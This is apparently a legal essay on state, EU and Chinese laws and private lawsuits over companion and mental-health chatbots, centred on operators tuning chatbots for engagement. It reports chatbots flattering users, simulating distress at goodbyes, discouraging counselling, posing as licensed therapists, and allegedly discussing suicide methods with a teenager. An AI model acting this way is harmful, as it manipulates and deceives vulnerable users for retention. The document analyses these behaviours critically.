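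Operators that build chatbots for social connection, emotional support or long human-like conversation would also have to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and to put a user's mental well-being ahead of their own interest in "user engagement or retention." An operator would have a hard time defending itself under that last requirement if it released the more engaging of two versions knowing that it left troubled users worse off.

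The bill covers users of all ages and operators with more than $100,000 in annual revenue or 5,000 monthly users. The attorney general could sue even if no user had been injured, much as the SEC could act against the newsletter publisher in *Capital Gains* without proving that subscribers had lost money. A user could sue only over an actual injury. She could recover her damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and could not waive these rights.

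The bill's drafting has two problems. An operator has to connect what a man said in March with what he says in June to notice that he has stopped seeing his friends, but the bill also orders operators to remove whatever links a conversation to a person before they store or analyze it. The second problem is that users would have to confirm at the start of every new interaction that they understand the chatbot is not human. The woman who talks about her marriage every night would soon be clicking "I understand" without reading it.

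S 963 would also require a license for any chatbot that deals substantially with health information. Applicants would submit evidence of effectiveness and endorsements from experts, and license holders would have to show how the chatbot compares with human experts. A company's license would be something like a psychologist's, except that the bill sets out no procedure for revoking it.

### Utah's rules for mental health chatbots

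Utah's HB 452, *Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, has been in force since May 7, 2025. It applies to generative chatbots that hold the sort of conversation a person would have with a licensed therapist, if either the company presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or a reasonable person would believe that it can. The law gives adults and children the same protection.

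The company may not sell users' messages or share them with outsiders, apart from narrow exceptions for health information. The chatbot may promote a product in conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The company also may not use what someone types to decide which product to advertise to them or how to present it. This ban resembles the rule for confessors, but it doesn't require proof that using a confidence harmed the user.

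One exception lets a company use a person's messages to decide whether to show an ad for the chatbot itself. An app could apparently detect that a user was in distress and offer a subscription at that moment. The psychologists' code forbids roughly this when it bans uninvited solicitation of vulnerable people.

The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order the company to hand over the money it made. The second remedy suits conflicts of interest because it removes the gain without requiring anyone to prove a loss.

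HB 452 also mentions engagement, but only in a legal defense. A company accused of unlicensed or unprofessional practice can defend itself by showing that it filed a written policy with the state and followed it. The policy must describe 15 procedures, including how the company "prioritizes user mental health and safety over engagement metrics or profit" and how it tests the chatbot to ensure that it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. A company that puts engagement first can't use the defense, but it doesn't break this part of the law.

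### New York's list of unsafe features

New York has gone further than Utah in regulating what chatbots say, but only for children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, saying that companies should not sell children chatbots that pretend to be their friends (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

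The New York State Senate's bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not provide to users under 18. A chatbot may not flatter them, express personal opinions, suggest that it has human emotions, or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with them. It may not ask unprompted questions about their feelings or encourage them to keep secrets, cut themselves off or avoid professional help. The list also covers sexually explicit material and the promotion of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The attorney general can add to the list other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

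One item prohibits outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails." This is much weaker than North Carolina's wording because the operator writes the guardrails. If an operator has no guardrail against talking people out of counseling, its chatbot can do so to keep a user without superseding any guardrail.

The ban on flattery may do more good. It applies whatever caused the flattery, so unlike a pure conflict-of-interest rule, it covers sycophancy that came from human ratings and that nobody at the company wanted.

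The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the operator's profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law gives families no right to sue. It defines a "responsible party," which includes any individual who controls an operator's compliance, but never uses the term again. An executive who approves an unsafe feature may still be open to a suit, since the attorney general can act against "any person." Lange proposes that companies name someone in advance, but the law doesn't require this.

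### California's two laws

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, has no rule on operators' conflicts of interest. According to *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill, operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must have a protocol for suicidal users and, from July 2027, report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The committee's staff treat ChatGPT and Gemini as chatbots that may meet the law's definition of a companion chatbot, so the law may cover far more than companion apps.

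SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on September 10, 2026, adds many duties toward children. Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). By default, a child's chatbot must not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and it must stop after an hour at a time or two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

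Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent certain chatbot behavior toward children, including discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Operators may not use personal information from a child's conversations to target ads, although an ad may respond to interest the child has just expressed in a product.

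An earlier draft came closer to a conflict-of-interest rule. In June the bill defined a chatbot as "sycophantic" if it endorsed what a user wanted and the main purpose or effect was "optimizing engagement." Industry groups called the definition subjective and asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. The enacted version doesn't mention engagement and requires reasonable measures against praise or flattery that is excessive for the context. A prosecutor no longer has to determine the flattery's purpose, although transcripts alone won't prove a violation if the operator took such measures. But an operator that tunes its chatbot to bring users back by subtler means than flattery faces less legal risk than it would have under the draft.

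SB 1119 contains a traditional conflict-of-interest rule, but it applies to the operator's auditors and does not stop a chatbot's advice from depending on whether it brings the user back. Large operators must have an independent child safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the operator, and its fee may not depend on what it finds. These terms apply unless a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1.

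Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and children who suffer actual harm can sue. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027. However, SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors without setting a later date for the deletion, so those duties seem to lapse on January 1, 2027, six months before their replacements begin.

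### Washington and the shared features of twelve laws

Washington's law is more precise than California's or New York's about how chatbots pressure users to stay. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. One of its eight examples is "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, spend less time with the chatbot or delete an account. Others include prompting the user to come back for emotional support and praising the user excessively to prolong use.

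The example of simulated distress closely matches replies that De Freitas and colleagues counted in their audit of companion apps, so an investigator could test for it with the same scripted goodbyes. The most effective tactic in their experiments was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. That hint doesn't simulate distress, so a court would have to decide whether it counts as a statement that discourages breaks or as a technique the legislature did not list.

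Governor Bob Ferguson signed Washington's bill on March 24, 2026, according to BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both users and the attorney general can sue. Oregon has similar limits. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), written before SB 1119, warned companies that complying with California's law would not be enough in either state.

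Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also imposed duties toward minors, which often include measures against manipulating them or maximizing their engagement, for instance by awarding points. The laws in New York and Rhode Island did not, but New York has since added such duties in a new law.

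Connecticut's rule is stricter than most. It forbids an operator from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the operator could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, so an operator that took reasonable measures may still violate it.

### What adults get

| Law | Duties toward all users | Extra duties toward minors | Main penalty | Main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
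| North Carolina S 963 (not enacted) | Loyalty, including prevention of dependence | None | Damages, or $1,000 per violation if greater | January 2027, if passed |
| Utah HB 452 | Limits on ads and data in mental health chatbots | None | $2,500 per violation | May 2025 |
| New York's 2025 law | AI notice, self-harm protocol | None | $15,000 per day | November 2025 |
| New York S9051B | Age check before an adult can use restricted features | Ban on twelve kinds of feature | $25,000 per violation | January 2027 |
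| California SB 243 | AI notice if users could be misled, self-harm protocol | Break reminders, limits on sexual content | Damages, or $1,000 per violation if greater | January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Age determination, or children's protections for everyone | Time limits, limits on ads, measures against pressure to return | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation | July 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | AI notice every three hours, self-harm protocol | Measures against manipulative engagement | Set by the Consumer Protection Act | January 2027 |

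New York's 2025 law covers users of all ages, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes. Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* gives the penalty for violating it.

The woman in the example is an adult. Once she has passed any age check, these laws require the operator to tell her that she is talking to software and to give her a hotline number if she mentions suicide. Unless she lives in Utah and uses a mental health chatbot, none of the enacted laws in the table limits how the operator may act on its interest in having her come back.

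Legislators have good reasons to start with children, who usually can't give legal consent and are easier to mislead. But professional duties of loyalty also protect adult clients, and the people who stayed to talk to Jessie, the companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, were all adults. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked California's legislators to extend SB 1119 to everyone. The legislators did so only for operators that choose not to determine their users' ages.

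### Laws against posing as a therapist

Other states have restricted who may offer therapy. In 2025, Illinois made it illegal for AI to hold therapeutic conversations of any kind with clients, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws devoted to chatbots that provide mental health care or claim to, including those of Illinois, Nevada and Utah. Several of the companion-chatbot laws also forbid operators from letting a chatbot present itself as a mental health professional, and Colorado's extends the ban to dietitians and lawyers.

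These licensing laws would cover Character.AI's persona named Therapist, which claimed to be a licensed counselor. They protect people from unqualified help, but even a qualified therapist can serve someone else's interests over the client's, which is the problem loyalty rules address.

An operator can also avoid a law about therapy by calling its product something else, as Replika's decision not to become a mental health app suggests. Relabeling is harder in Utah, where the test is whether a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can help with a mental health condition. But that test still leaves out a chatbot that seems able to help only with problems like an unhappy marriage, which isn't a mental health condition.

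### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, for users of any age. Article 5 prohibits systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

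A regulator can rely on a technique's effect without proving that the company meant to distort anyone's behavior. But Article 5 also requires significant harm, which makes it very different from a conflict-of-interest rule. A plea that keeps someone talking for another minute would hardly meet that requirement, though a year of advice that left a user more isolated might, if anyone could show that the chatbot was responsible.

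The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative and addictive design in consumer services. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve it before it became law.

China's rules on human-like AI services regulate design goals. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 and has since issued final rules. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling them psychologically or making them dependent. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. A ban on goals fits the conflict-of-interest problem better than a list of forbidden phrases, but a company can easily describe the same goal as user satisfaction.

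### Vague terms

New York's law is the most open to the complaint that operators can't tell what it forbids. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The forum gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that," which might be encouragement or illegal flattery (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

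The forum also finds it unclear whether a single unexpected reply is enough for a violation, because the law covers features that produce such output "at any point" in an interaction. If a chatbot sent New York's teenagers a million replies a day and one in a thousand was flattering, counting each flattering reply as a violation would expose the operator to up to $25 million in penalties a day. No method of training could reliably bring the rate to zero. California and Washington avoid this problem by requiring only reasonable measures, which is fairer to careful operators but leaves more to argue about in court.

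The objection would also apply to a general duty of loyalty, because "significantly conflict" and "best interests" are at least as vague as "flattery." However, fiduciary law has used similar terms for centuries, and courts have worked out their meaning case by case. A narrower rule against using return rates to choose between versions of a chatbot would be far clearer, since a company's records would usually show whether it had done so.

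### The forgotten allergy

New York restricts a chatbot's use of anything personal that a child told it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. In the forum's example, according to Brinsa, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use that information to warn the child.

The restriction has a sensible purpose. A chatbot that remembers a child's troubles seems more like a friend, and the same information could be used to keep the child talking. But therapists also remember what clients tell them, and professional rules limit how they may use this information without requiring them to forget it.

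California's law turns off a chatbot's memory of a child's conversations by default, but its definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe, such as an allergy. New York's attorney general can issue rules to carry out New York's law, and those rules might interpret the word "use" to allow a similar exception, though it would be better for the legislature to add one.

### Critics and sponsors

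Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, called S9051B deeply flawed. According to Brinsa, the group warned that companies might have to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* similarly argued that an earlier version covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface.

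The law exempts tools that an operator offers solely for research or technical assistance, if they can't discuss anything else. A program that only checks code would probably qualify, but ChatGPT would not, even for a student who uses it only for algebra. A general assistant can still give good help with algebra without flattering the student or claiming to be his friend, so the flattery ban need not make it much less useful to him. The limits on memory and opinions are a bigger problem, since a tutor might reasonably remember that he gets anxious before exams.

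CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill. It argued that New York was adding a conflicting layer of rules before anyone could measure the effect of the 2025 law. TechNet, another trade association, made much the same argument about SB 1119. The objection has some merit, because legislators have little evidence about which rules work. But the earlier laws mostly require notices and suicide protocols, so measuring their effects would not show whether limits on engagement techniques protect anyone.

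State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the New York bill, answered the industry's general case by citing "dozens of tragic, chatbot-related cases around the country," City & State (2026) reported. The sponsor's memo is closer to the conflict-of-interest argument. According to Brinsa, it describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them and use guilt to extend the conversation. The state Assembly passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

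The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, doubts that chatbots are dangerously habit-forming. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) criticized an earlier New York bill, A6767, that would have required reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against "encouraging increased engagement." The paper pointed out that people had voiced the same fears about television, video games and social media.

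Washington's legislators anticipated this comparison. They wrote into their law that companion chatbots, unlike social media or video games, can imitate empathy, affection and intimacy. This difference is real but doesn't prove that chatbots are addictive, and the trial by OpenAI and MIT left that question open. ITIF's argument is therefore reasonable against a law justified only by addiction. It is much weaker against a conflict-of-interest rule, which is justified by the risk of biased advice, because people ask chatbots, unlike televisions, for advice on matters such as whether to see a couples counselor.

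### Age checks for everyone

Because the law protects only children, New York's operators must check every user's age from January before providing any of the restricted features. A user can declare that he is a minor, but his word alone isn't enough to show that he is an adult. Operators must offer more than one method of checking, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them. They generally have to delete the information afterward.

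Some adults will refuse to prove their age. A 70-year-old widower who enjoys his evenings with a companion app would have to prove his to an operator that already knows a great deal about him. If he refused, the chatbot could not claim to feel anything or use what he told it yesterday about his late wife. In California, his three-hour conversation might be stopped after one hour if the operator didn't know his age and had chosen to treat all its users as children.

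Washington's duties toward minors apply only if the operator has directed the chatbot at minors or knows that the user is one. This spares adults an age check but gives operators a reason not to learn users' ages. California's system relies partly on a signal that a parent sets up on the user's device and that gives only an age range. This seems the least intrusive of the three approaches.

A rule that applied to everyone would not require age checks. An operator can stop its chatbot from pretending to be hurt when users say goodbye, or stop choosing models by how often users return, without knowing anyone's age. Children may still need additional protection, particularly from sexual content, so such a rule would reduce the need for age checks but not eliminate it.

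### Federal preemption

Congress could override all of these laws with a federal statute but has not done so, and Levy describes it as doing little to regulate AI. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. This one directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and called for a proposal for federal legislation, but one that would leave state child safety laws alone.

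That exception gives states another reason to limit their laws to minors. The federal government could more easily challenge a duty of loyalty toward adults, like the one in North Carolina's bill.

The best argument for preemption is that an operator can't easily run fifty versions of one chatbot. For example, New York prohibits a child's chatbot from using an earlier disclosure, while California lets a parent turn memory on. But an operator can usually comply with both by following the stricter rule on each point. A federal law that removed the state rules without replacing them would also leave users with even less protection.

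### Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech

Industry groups have objected to both New York's and California's laws on First Amendment grounds. Courts have only begun to decide whether the amendment covers what a chatbot writes. California's committee staff argue that a language model doesn't convey a message that a person chose beforehand. They rely partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select posts. Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the connection between an AI system's actions and a person's right to speak.

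Oddly, under this reasoning, the more deliberately an operator writes a clinging character, the stronger its free-speech argument could become. Nobody at OpenAI composed the flattery that GPT-4o produced in April 2025, so on Barrett's approach it would have relatively weak protection. But somebody made a deliberate creative choice to instruct one of xAI's characters to be jealous. The law professor Eugene Volokh and his coauthors, whom the committee quotes, acknowledge that output carefully crafted to reflect people's own views may be a conduit for their ideas.

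If the replies are speech, two Supreme Court decisions make it risky for a state to argue that it already regulates therapists' speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the case about California's notices for pregnancy centers, the court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. It recognized two situations in which it had allowed more regulation. States may require professionals to make the factual disclosures that *Zauderer* covers, and they may regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech, as malpractice law and informed-consent rules do.

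*Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) tested how far the second situation extends. Colorado had banned licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, argued that the ban restricted her speech. The lower courts had treated it as a regulation of professional conduct. The Supreme Court ruled for Chiles. It held that the law, as applied to her talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts should have reviewed it much more strictly. A state therefore can't defend a ban on certain chatbot replies just by saying that therapists face the same kind of ban.

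Some of the restrictions would survive this better than others. Colorado's law allowed counselors to support one kind of goal and not the other, but a ban on chatbots pretending to be abandoned when a user says goodnight favors no viewpoint. It also resembles long-standing consumer laws against deceiving customers. New York's ban on personal opinions is much more vulnerable because it covers a chatbot's opinion of a novel as well as its opinion of a child's parents.

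A rule about the operator's interest might be the easiest to defend. If a state forbade companies to use return rates when choosing between versions of a chatbot, it would be regulating a business decision, and the chosen version could still say anything. Operators could reply that choosing a model is like choosing which posts to show, which *Moody* treated as expression. They could also cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing, because the law singled out particular speakers and messages. *Sorrell* is a greater threat to Utah's limits on advertising than to a rule about return rates, which would apply regardless of what the chatbot says or sells.

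## Private lawsuits over chatbot harm

The new chatbot statutes do little for adults, so those who believe a chatbot gave them self-serving advice would have to rely mostly on older law. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases typically combine product liability and negligence claims, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and some add wrongful death, emotional distress or unjust enrichment. The firm's list doesn't include breach of fiduciary duty, the claim that best fits a conflict of interest.

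### Five claims for one user

Suppose the woman who talks about her marriage every night pays $20 a month for a companion app. After six months she asks whether to see a couples counselor, and the chatbot suggests that she wait. She subscribes for another year. Her marriage then ends, and she spends $3,000 on treatment for depression. She sues and obtains the operator's records, which show that it tested two versions of the chatbot and released the one that recommended counselors less readily, because more users came back to it.

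| Claim | What she must prove | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of fiduciary duty | The operator undertook to act in her interest and put its own first | Damages, or the operator's profits |
| Professional malpractice | A professional relationship, work below the profession's standard, and a resulting injury | Damages |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a resulting injury | Damages |
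| Product liability | A product, a defect in its design or warnings, and a resulting injury | Damages |
| Unfair business practices (California) | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice that cost her money or property | A court order, and some of her money back |

The operator's records are excellent evidence of disloyalty, but they help the plaintiff only if the operator owed her a duty of loyalty. She would have to persuade a court that the app's design and its months of attentive replies amounted to an undertaking to act in her interest. She would have a fair chance under the test New Jersey applies to clergy and a poor one under New York's.

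A chatbot user's malpractice claim would probably fail if the app never claimed to be a therapist. The claim would be stronger if she had confided in a persona that said it had a license, since courts can hold someone who poses as a professional to a professional's standard. She would still need an expert to testify that a competent therapist would have referred her elsewhere.

A negligence claim does not require the operator to have held a license or acted from a selfish motive. The operator knew it had a version that referred people more readily, which helps the plaintiff show a lack of care. The kind of harm she suffered weakens her claim, because courts readily recognize a duty to avoid causing physical injury but are wary of claims for distress or a broken marriage alone. Her claim would be much stronger if she had been hospitalized after a suicide attempt.

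Physical injury also matters in product liability, but a plaintiff there would not always have to show that the operator was careless. Courts in many states ask whether the maker could have used a safer design, and a safer version that the operator tested and rejected is very strong evidence that it could. Companies that routinely test two versions of their products create this kind of evidence against themselves.

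The operator would reply that the plaintiff is complaining about advice, and that advice is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The plaintiff's best answer is that she objects to how the operator chose the chatbot, regardless of what it told her.

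California's Unfair Competition Law fits her case fairly well. She paid $360 in subscriptions, and she could argue that she would have canceled had she known how the operator chose the chatbot. She could recover some of the $360 but none of the $3,000. A court order might help more, because a judge could forbid the operator from choosing the chatbot's next version by return rate.

### Why a loyalty claim can reach profits

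If the woman won her loyalty claim, she could ask for the operator's profit instead of compensation. Suppose she would have canceled after six months if the chatbot had sent her to a counselor. Instead, the operator collected another 12 payments of $20, or $240, and spent perhaps $60 on computing, for a profit of $180. If 100,000 users were in her position, the total would be $18 million.

She would not have to show that a counselor could have saved her marriage, which nobody can know. In *Burrow v. Arce* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that a lawyer who commits a clear and serious breach of loyalty may have to give up some or all of the fee, even if the client lost nothing. Workers and families in that case had settled claims over a chemical plant explosion for close to $190 million, of which their lawyers took more than $60 million. Some of the clients accused the lawyers of settling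 without proper regard for their individual cases.

Making fiduciaries give up gains from disloyalty, even when the client can't prove a loss, is meant to remove the temptation to be disloyal. Otherwise disloyalty would often be profitable, particularly in work such as counseling, where losses are hard to measure. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Capital Gains*, the newsletter case.

To get this remedy, the woman would still have to prove the breach and reasonably estimate the profit that came from it. Under *Burrow*, judges also decide how much of a fee is fair to forfeit. California's unfair competition law offers no equivalent remedy, because the state's supreme court held in *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin Corp.* (2003) that private plaintiffs can recover only money or property in which they have an ownership interest. Under that law, the operator would have to return part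 of her subscription but could keep whatever else it gained.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most important ruling so far came in a lawsuit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations, some of them romantic, with characters on Character.AI. She sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court. Google had licensed Character Technologies' technology and hired its founders.

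In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about ideas the characters expressed. She also found that the company owed a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. She let the claim for unjust enrichment proceed but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

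Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on terms they did not publish, so no court will decide that question in her case.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but its distinction between design and ideas would help a plaintiff who objects to an engagement target. An operator that chooses a model based on how often users return has made a design decision, regardless of the content of the model's responses.

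### *Raine* and the other suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. Their claims are product liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm conversations to increase engagement. This allegation is close to an accusation of disloyalty, but the Raines use it to argue that OpenAI acted deliberately.

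OpenAI answered that Adam had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. No jury appears to have returned a verdict in this or any similar case against OpenAI.

There are now many private lawsuits over chatbot harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on October 14, 2026, on top of a dozen earlier ones. California's courts have grouped many of the earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14.

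One adult plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). His case is closer to the woman's than Adam Raine's is, but it also involves a threat to life. Someone whose only complaint is a year of slightly biased advice would have trouble finding a lawyer, because the damages would hardly cover the fees.

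### Claims of unlicensed practice

None of the leading complaints appears to plead breach of fiduciary duty. Lawyers have little reason to add that claim when a death or serious injury supports simpler ones, and they would first have to persuade a court that an operator can be a fiduciary.

Several plaintiffs have accused operators of acting as unlicensed professionals. The Raines' unfair competition claim alleges that OpenAI broke California's ban on practicing psychology without a license. A plaintiff can base an unfair competition claim on a violation of another statute, even one that gives her no right to sue. Garcia's consumer-protection claim relied partly on characters that presented themselves as therapists. Conway let it proceed but did not hold that a chatbot had practiced therapy, and the case settled before a court decided that question.

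Other plaintiffs make similar accusations about medicine. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure drug (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which led him to put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If so, he was using one chatbot as both doctor and minister, though a court could judge the medical advice without judging the religious guidance.

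All of these are complaints about competence, so a licensing violation may help to show a lack of care but not disloyalty.

### A suit without an injured user

Plaintiffs can also use the unfair competition law against a company before anyone proves that a particular user was injured. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order but no damages. The practices it challenges include developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

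The suit concerns catastrophic risk, but an advocacy group could bring the same kind of claim against engagement targets. The group would have to show a loss of its own. California's supreme court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice, but not by spending that time on the lawsuit itself. The group would also have to persuade a judge that choosing chatbots by how often users return is unfair. Its request would be narrower and more practical than a halt to frontier AI.

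### What the social media trials add

A jury has already found that a design meant to hold people's attention can be negligent. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it to be paid by Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. New Mexico's attorney general won a separate verdict against Meta the day before the Los Angeles verdict.

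The jurors had to consider features such as endless scrolling and autoplay videos, and decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. They could not blame the companies for what other people had posted. A "substantial factor" need not be the main cause, which helps plaintiffs who were already troubled when they started using the product.

Jurors can separate design from content more easily on Instagram than on a chatbot, because other people write Instagram's posts, while a chatbot's operator controls both the design and the content. The operator therefore can't use social media companies' defense that other people wrote the content, but jurors will also find it harder to tell which part of the harm came from the design. A judge could probably separate a notification or a memory feature from the conversation, but not the tone of a reply.

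Other plaintiffs have had less success. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The ruling does not affect claims by users, but it suggests that schools, clinics and others who deal with the consequences of heavy chatbot use may find it hard to sue operators for the cost.

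### Proving the cause

Causation is the hardest thing to prove in most of these cases. Harm that follows heavy use may have come from the loneliness or distress that led someone to the chatbot. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act and not held others liable for it, though many make exceptions when the defendant's conduct made it foreseeable.

Chat logs give the plaintiffs better evidence than families usually have. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, painted a picture before his death and wrote on the back that "the flourishing mind" suffers among people. His father told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia," a Greek term for a good life, came up 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). The logs suggest that the conversations influenced how Mathias described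 his unhappiness, but they can't show what he would have done without those conversations.

OpenAI also disputes that it owed a duty in some of these cases. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In California it can cite *Nally*, where the court found that pastors had no duty to prevent a suicide. But *Nally* was about counselors who failed to act. The Raines accuse ChatGPT of making things worse, and a company that supplies something harmful is in a weaker position than a bystander who fails to help.

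### Speech, Section 230 and arbitration

Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the characters wrote. Judge Conway let the company raise that right but was not prepared to hold so early in the case that the output was speech. An appeals court may well disagree. Even then, negligence and product liability rules would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a statute banning particular opinions, because they apply to everyone who causes harm.

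Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what other people post. A company loses that protection for information it is responsible for creating, even "in part." A chatbot writes its own replies, so the defense looks weak, and Character Technologies did not use it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case. OpenAI has raised it against the Raines. An operator has a better argument when another user wrote the persona, though the user who created the Therapist character did not write its millions of replies.

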